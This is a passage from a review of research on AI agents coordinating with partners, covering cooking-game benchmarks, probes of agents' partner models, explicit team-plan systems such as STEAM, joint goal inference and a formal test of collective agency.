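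*Theory of Scene* (2026) tests later models and methods on a simpler version of the task. It uses recipes from Collab-Overcooked in an open kitchen, where either agent can reach everything and both know the recipe. Nearly every episode ended with a finished dish, so the paper compares the number of dishes delivered in 50 steps. Cooperation was optional in this kitchen, so the results don't show that language models have solved the original problem. The experimenters also removed the request action, so they could no longer score who asked and who answered.

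Models still do poorly in harder kitchens. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 20 kitchens to run from overhead images, with a single model controlling both cooks. GPT-6 Astra completed the most orders, at 35 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 completed 9 per cent. In the three kitchens that required handovers, Astra completed 7 of 12 orders (58 per cent). A scripted program that had the location of everything but used handovers only as a last resort completed one (8 per cent).

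Astra can thus organise handovers between two cooks when the task requires them. But it decides for both cooks, though in separate calls, so it doesn't have to work with a partner that thinks differently. It played each kitchen only once under each set of conditions, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Jiao and colleagues also note that they measured results and valid commands, neither of which measures coordination directly.

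*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a measure by scoring coordination separately. Its game, ALEM, is a survival world where teams gather materials, build and fight. Some achievements count as coordination, such as agents mining the same block at the same moment, or one agent finishing within a short time what another began. On the hardest setting, teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 per cent of the available reward for ordinary tasks and 17.5 per cent of the reward for coordination. Teams of GPT-5.4 did nearly as well on ordinary tasks, earning 11.8 per cent, but earned only 4.2 per cent of the reward for coordination.

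GPT-5.4's agents also traded more items with one another than those of any other model, about 49 trades compared with 29 for Gemini's, but they revived fallen teammates half as often. Counting only trades would have ranked GPT-5.4 as the better team player, so the result can depend heavily on what is counted. Biswas and colleagues count only exchanges that lead to the goal, because not all trades do.

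All these teams consisted of copies of one model. When Tessera and colleagues mixed models, the teams made more progress on ordinary tasks than teams of copies but scored lower for coordination. Some apparent skill at coordination may therefore depend on having a partner that reasons the same way. COLE similarly passed onions to its copy but ignored onions from an unfamiliar partner.

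## What agents represent: models of the partner and joint plans

A handover looks the same whether the agent predicted that its partner would take the onion or had a joint plan that assigned the partner to take it. To tell the two apart, researchers can examine the numbers the agent's network holds in memory during a game. They can also compare the agent with programs whose designers explicitly coded a joint plan.

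### An agent that assigns its partner's work

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether an ordinary network that trains with many partners would learn to keep track of what its current one is like, without any component designed for the purpose. They used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. The memory, or hidden state, was a list of 128 numbers that the network updated at every step,

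$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. Training rewarded delivered soups, with small extra rewards early on for filling the pot and starting to cook. Nothing in the training rewarded knowledge of the partner.

The partners could do two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Their speed at each job depended on a cooldown, the number of steps they had to wait between actions. During training, each partner's two cooldowns were drawn at random from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, so a partner could be quick with ingredients (1) but very slow at serving (9). The agent always had a cooldown of 2. Unusually, it could also choose at any step which job its partner worked on, and the partner always obeyed.

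Mon-Williams and colleagues tested the agent in five layouts no larger than five squares by five, including versions of Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. They compared it with a recurrent agent trained with only one partner and with a network that had no memory. The agent trained with varied partners delivered more soup than either. Its partners also spent more time on whichever job they did faster, so the agent was evidently using information about their speeds.

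This result depended on the agent's speed. When the researchers made the agent faster, it settled on a strategy that ignored the partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn at all. An agent seems to develop knowledge of its partner only when the partner's work makes enough difference to the score.

### What the probes found

To find out whether the agent's memory contained the partner's speeds, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as its input. For each possible speed $k$, it computes a weighted sum

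$$s_k=w_k\cdot\bar h_t+b_k,$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the agent's average memory up to step $t$, and it picks the speed with the highest sum. Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ and leaves the agent alone. If such a simple classifier can work out the partner's speed, the memory must contain the information in a fairly direct form.

In each of the five layouts, the researchers recorded the agent's memory during 20 games with each of 46 partners. They trained the probes on 16 of the 20 games and tested them on the other four. They did the same for the agent that had trained with one partner and for a "non-influential" agent that had trained with varied partners but couldn't choose their jobs.

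The paper plots the probes' accuracy but gives no percentages in the text. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, as expected when the agent has seen nothing yet. Accuracy then rose for all three agents. It was highest for the agent that assigned jobs and much lower for the non-influential agent, which scored below even the agent that had trained with only one partner.

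That last agent had no reason to learn to tell fast partners from slow ones, yet the probes could partly do so from its memory. A fast partner fills pots sooner, which changes what the agent observes, so almost any memory of those observations will contain some information about the partner's speed. Finding that information therefore doesn't show that the agent uses it. Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the information is present without any learning. The comparison with random numbers can't show this, because those numbers aren't derived from a game.

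The contrast between the agents is better evidence, but it has weaknesses too. The non-influential agent's partner apparently did one job in the first half of each game and the other in the second, so the first half gave no evidence of the partner's speed at the second job. The probes were also tested on the same 46 partners they were trained on, so their accuracy doesn't show that they could predict a new partner's speed.

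Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a follow-up that could show whether an agent uses its memory of a partner. The experimenter would copy the memory from the end of one game into the start of another with a new partner. If the memory described a partner who served quickly, and the agent told its new partner to serve from the first step regardless of that partner's skills, this would show that the agent was using the memory to make its choices.

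### A change of partner, and agents that cannot see

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner in the middle of a game. The agent had trained with such changes in about half its games, at unpredictable times. In the tests, the first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving. After 300 of 600 steps, a partner with the opposite strengths replaced it. Soup production recovered in all three layouts tested. The agent had kept the first partner mostly on ingredients, but it moved the second mostly to serving. Its memory also came to resemble that of an agent that had played with the second type of partner all along. So the agent wasn't just sticking to its first assignment, but a best responder that updates its beliefs would make the same change.

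The researchers then limited the agent's observations to its own position, its direction and what it was holding. The partners of these blind agents only prepared ingredients, some partners reliably and others mostly at random. Blind agents that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

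Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents, too, developed internal models of their partners. But their figures are scores, which show that these agents coped well with good and bad partners but don't show what the agents' memories contained. The blind agents also couldn't tell their partners what to do and could only decide how much of the work to do themselves. So control over the partner may be just one of several conditions that make it useful to know how good the partner is.

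What the sighted agent learned fits the role of a manager at least as well as that of a teammate. A head chef who decides who chops and who serves has to know how fast each cook is, but she doesn't need to know what any of them intends. She would need the same sort of information about two ovens. The partner in this experiment is somewhat like an oven, because it switches between two speeds and can neither suggest a better arrangement nor refuse.

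The agent has a plan for the pair in a limited sense, because it chooses its own action and its partner's job together to raise their shared score. But Bratman's conditions apply to both parties, and here the agent plans while the partner complies. Managers also have joint plans, so a joint plan inside an agent is not enough to make it a teammate.

### Predicting the partner's next move

Unlike those agents, Zhang and colleagues' Cross-Environment Co-Play agent is trained to predict its partner, because it learns to predict the next state of the game, much as AssistanceZero learns to predict the human's next action. Its knowledge of partners therefore comes partly from its design. That knowledge seems to help, since agents trained without the prediction task did clearly worse in cross-play.

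Zhang and colleagues tested how well the agent anticipated its partner by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the next state the agent predicted. The difference gives the predicted move (up, down, left, right or none). They ran this test with AI partners and with 73 people. Each person played one 200-step game with this agent and one with each of five other agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent had the highest average score with people as well.

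The agent predicted its partner's next move well above chance (20 per cent, with five possible moves) for AI partners and above chance for people, though it had never trained with a person. But a rule that always predicts the same move again would also beat chance, because someone walking along a corridor usually keeps walking. The result shows that the agent anticipates steps, but not whether it knows where the partner is going or why.

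The agent predicted higher-scoring people more accurately. Zhang and colleagues think skilled players are easier to predict. Some people may also have happened to play like the agent's training partners, which would make them easier to predict and to cook with.

The agent's memory also held information about its partner's skill. A linear classifier could use it to tell whether an AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the classifier's accuracy rose as the game went on. The same method failed with an agent trained by self-play in many kitchens. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to games with people, its predictions loosely matched the participants' reported experience with Overcooked.

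They then checked whether the partner's skill made any difference to what the agent did. They picked out situations that the agent had met more than ten times with partners from each stage $z$, and measured how much its choice of action depended on the stage:

$$I(A;Z\mid s)=\frac13\sum_{z}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)$ gives the agent's action probabilities in situation $s$ with partners from stage $z$, and $\bar\pi$ is their average over the three stages. The measure is zero if the agent acts the same way with partners from every stage. In all five original layouts, it was significantly higher than when the researchers shuffled the stage labels. Because each comparison uses the same kitchen situation, the difference must come from what the agent remembers of the game. This is better evidence than a probe provides because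 it connects the agent's memory to its actions.

Zhang and colleagues say that the memory captures a broad level of skill rather than what a particular partner intends. This falls short of what theories of joint action describe, because two cooks can each know exactly how skilled the other is without knowing what they are doing together.

### STEAM, a program with explicit team plans

STEAM's team plans are written into the program, so no probes are needed to find them. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes how Milind Tambe built it in the 1990s, after a series of failures with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. The pilots' coordination scripts covered only situations the programmers had foreseen. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off the fighting and flew home, leaving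 the others at the battle position.

STEAM implements Cohen and Levesque's duty to tell teammates when a goal is finished or hopeless. Besides plans for a single pilot, it has "team operators", which are activities of the whole team, such as engaging the enemy. Each pilot keeps its own copy of a team state, a record of what the members all believe. Before a team activity starts, the leader announces it and the others confirm. After that, any pilot, including the commander, can end the activity only by updating the team state, which requires telling the others.

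STEAM also records how an activity depends on each member's role. If the team loses a scout it needs, STEAM starts a repair, which is itself a team activity. The pilots work out who can take over and isn't already doing something essential, and the replacement announces its new role to everyone. When the orders didn't list any scouts, another group took on the job. When a lone scout crashed and nobody could replace it, the company flew home instead of waiting. These rules implement something close to the mutual support that Bratman described.

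Constant announcements would be slow and, near an enemy, dangerous. STEAM therefore sends a message about the end of an activity only if

$$\tau\,C_{mt}>C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the others don't already know, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the resulting mix-up and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Suppose that a mix-up would cost 50 and a message costs 2. A pilot who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the others haven't noticed should speak, because $0.1\times50=5$ is more than 2. If the chance is only 2 per cent, the expected loss is 1 and the pilot should stay silent. A team of pilots that always communicated sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as a team that followed the rule, which still carried out its missions.

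Tambe built STEAM's pilots to be teammates, but they speak only when they expect a gain, as a best responder would. He argues that this is consistent with the theory, which commits members to making sure that everyone knows but doesn't require a message when the others probably know already. But an observer who saw only the messages couldn't tell a STEAM pilot from a well-informed best responder. The commitment is in the code, which has a rule that a pilot can't drop a team activity privately.

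### Asking what we want

STEAM's pilots settle on a plan by radio, but cooks and builders in many of these games can't talk. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, describe an approach called the Imagined We that can work without messages. Ideally, a single mind would know everything the members know and direct them all. Since no such mind exists, each member imagines one that uses only information public to the group, works out what it would have everyone do, and does her own part. The members coordinate smoothly as long as they all imagine roughly the same mind.

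Stacy and colleagues count a cooking program by Rose Wang and colleagues (2020) as an example of such joint reasoning. In its method, Bayesian delegation, each cook infers from the others' movements which part of the recipe they are working on, then decides whether to join in or do something else.

When the members don't all know the goal, each can ask, "What do we want, given what we have done so far?" Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, set out the calculation for a human and a robot treated as one planning agent. For each possible goal $g$, the program first works out a joint plan $\pi_g$. In this plan, an action $a$ in state $s$ has the probability

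$$\pi_g(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q_g(s,a)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q_g(s,a')/T\big)},$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the cost of the cheapest joint plan that starts with $a$. The constant $T$ allows for mistakes, and a higher value makes wasteful actions more likely. The program then gives each goal a weight and updates it after every pair of actions,

$$w_t^{g}=w_{t-1}^{g}\;\pi_g(a_{1,t})\;\pi_g(a_{2,t}).$$

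Dividing a goal's weight by the sum of all the weights gives its probability.

Suppose a person and a robot can make either onion soup or tomato soup. Both soups are worth the same, and the pair haven't chosen one yet. The table shows three moves, with invented probabilities.

| Event | Chance if we are making onion soup | Chance if we are making tomato soup | Weight of onion | Weight of tomato | Probability of onion |
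|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Person steps into the middle of the room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Robot steps towards the onions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Person picks up an onion | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.96 |

The third row is surprising because the robot treats its own step as evidence about the goal. It may have stepped towards the onions by chance. But if the person makes the same calculation, she also arrives at 0.80 and has a reason to pick up an onion, so the two can settle on a goal that neither of them proposed.

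AssistanceZero counts only the human's moves as evidence about the blueprint, which is correct for its task. If it placed a stone based on a guess and then counted its own move as evidence, it would become more confident in the guess without having learned anything about the blueprint. Reasoning about what "we" want makes sense while partners are still choosing a goal together, but once the partner has chosen, the assistant should work out what the partner wants.

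An instruction is one more factor at the start of the calculation. If the person says "pass me an onion", which has a probability of 0.6 when they are making onion soup and 0.01 when they are making tomato soup, the probability of onion soup starts at about 0.98. Ying and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely an instruction was under each plan. They acknowledge that two people who really shared one mind would not need instructions, but defend the model as a useful simplification because it saves an observer from working out what each partner believes about the other.

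In a test of the model, 120 people watched animations of a human and a robot fetching one of four coloured gems from behind locked doors. Half the participants also saw the human's instruction. At several points in each animation, participants marked which gems the team might be after. The model's probabilities correlated with their answers at 0.96, and instructions made the inferences faster and more certain.

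The participants' answers suggest that people interpret a pair's actions as aimed at a common goal, roughly as the model does. Because the participants only observed, their answers don't show whether they would enjoy playing with a robot that reasons this way. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later built an assistant that acts on this kind of inference.

Joint reasoning can also make a vague message useful. In simulations by Stacy and colleagues, one player knew which item was the target but could name only its colour or its shape. With nine items, every word fitted at least two. In trials where asking for help was the best choice, pairs using the Imagined We earned 71.5 per cent of what a single controller with full information would have earned. Pairs that considered only who should fetch the item earned 19.4 per cent, and pairs that considered only what the word meant earned 3.7 per cent. An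 Imagined We player who hears "red" gives little weight to a red item that the speaker could easily fetch herself. But both players ran the same program, so these are in effect self-play scores, and a partner who imagined a different "we" might lower them considerably.

### Looking for a joint plan inside a trained network

In these programs, designers supplied the joint plan. A trained network might learn one on its own, but it would be hard to recognise. Finding the partner's next job in the agent's memory with a probe wouldn't show that the agent has a joint plan, because an agent that only chooses its best response to its partner needs that information too.

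Copying memories between games wouldn't distinguish a joint plan from a model of the partner either. Suppose an experimenter copies an agent's memory from a game in Counter Circuit where the cooks passed onions over the counter into a game where each cook has been carrying her own. If the agent starts putting onions on the counter, it may have acquired a plan for both cooks, or just as easily a belief that this partner picks onions up, which makes passing them the best response.

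A best responder's choice depends on what it expects its partner to do, while a team reasoner derives both its choice and that expectation from the best joint plan. An experimenter could therefore try to change only the expectation. In a game like Hi-Lo, this would mean finding where the agent represents the probability that its partner will choose Hi, and lowering it from just above one third to just below. With the payoffs used earlier, a best responder would switch to Lo when the probability fell below one third. A team reasoner would be more likely to keep choosing Hi, at least until it had good reason to think its partner wasn't reasoning as part of the team.

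Such an experiment is possible only if the network represents its expectation separately from everything else, which it may not do. The experiment would also have trouble identifying cautious team reasoners, because they give up on a partner they expect to choose badly. Still, it would test how the choice depends on the expectation, which neither a score nor a probe can do.

### When two agents count as one

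Another approach leaves the inside of the agents alone and asks whether the pair behaves like a single agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a formal criterion for this. They compare two models of the same situation, a detailed one in which each member makes her own decisions and a simpler one in which a single agent decides for the group. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what happens, both in the original situation and after changes to it, such as a change in the payoffs. In simplified notation, the requirement is

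$$P_{\text{members}}\big(\tau(V)\mid y\big)=P_{\text{single}}\big(V^{*}\mid\omega(y)\big)$$

for every change $y$ under consideration. $V$ stands for everything that happens in the detailed model, and $\tau$ summarises it in the terms of the simpler model, whose own events are $V^{*}$. The function $\omega$ translates the change into those terms as well. If a game has several equilibria, the two models must allow the same set of outcomes.

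One of their examples has the payoffs of Hi-Lo. Two best responders can end up at either equilibrium, but a single agent choosing for both would always pick (Hi, Hi). So by this criterion, two best responders with a shared reward don't form a collective agent.

The result changes if each player reasons as a "first mover", choosing as if the other will adapt to her choice. She then picks Hi, because the other player's best reply gives them both 2 if she picks Hi but only 1 if she picks Lo. The pair always reaches (Hi, Hi) and so counts as one agent. But neither player asked what the two of them should do, so a pair can meet the criterion without team reasoning. If several combinations tie for best, as with the nine identical levers, two first movers may aim for different ones and so fail to behave as one agent.

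The members of a team needn't represent each other. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts, a critic that tries to predict the reward accurately and an actor that chooses actions the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the two together meet the criterion for an agent that aims at it. They describe their approach as behavioural, in contrast to philosophical accounts that require partners to have each other in mind.

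To apply the criterion to a trained pair of cooks, an experimenter would have to change the payoffs and let the pair respond. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members' policies never respond to such changes can be an agent only in a trivial sense. The policies of networks that have stopped learning don't respond, so the experimenter would need to train the pair further after each change.

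In the earlier example, two cooks earned 80 points by passing onions over the counter and 30 if only one of them used it. Suppose an experimenter starts with a kitchen in which carrying earns 100, so both cooks carry, and then gradually lengthens the walk so that carrying earns less. A single agent controlling both cooks would switch to passing as soon as carrying earned less than 80. Two best responders would keep carrying until it earned less than 30, because until then neither could gain by changing alone. The experimenter could therefore tell whether the pair was behaving as one agent or two by checking whether it switched near 80 or near 30, although a switch somewhere in between might mean that the agents had stumbled on the better method while exploring.

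A group can also meet the criterion to a degree. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and predicted how much each country would pollute, treating each country as a single agent. When countries decided by median vote, the predictions had 88.6 per cent less error than the assumption that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9.3 per cent worse than that assumption. Researchers could measure pairs of cooks in the same way, by testing how much better a single-agent model predicts their response to new payoffs than the assumption of no change. The same measure could work for a person paired with an agent, if the person played enough games to notice that the payoffs had changed.
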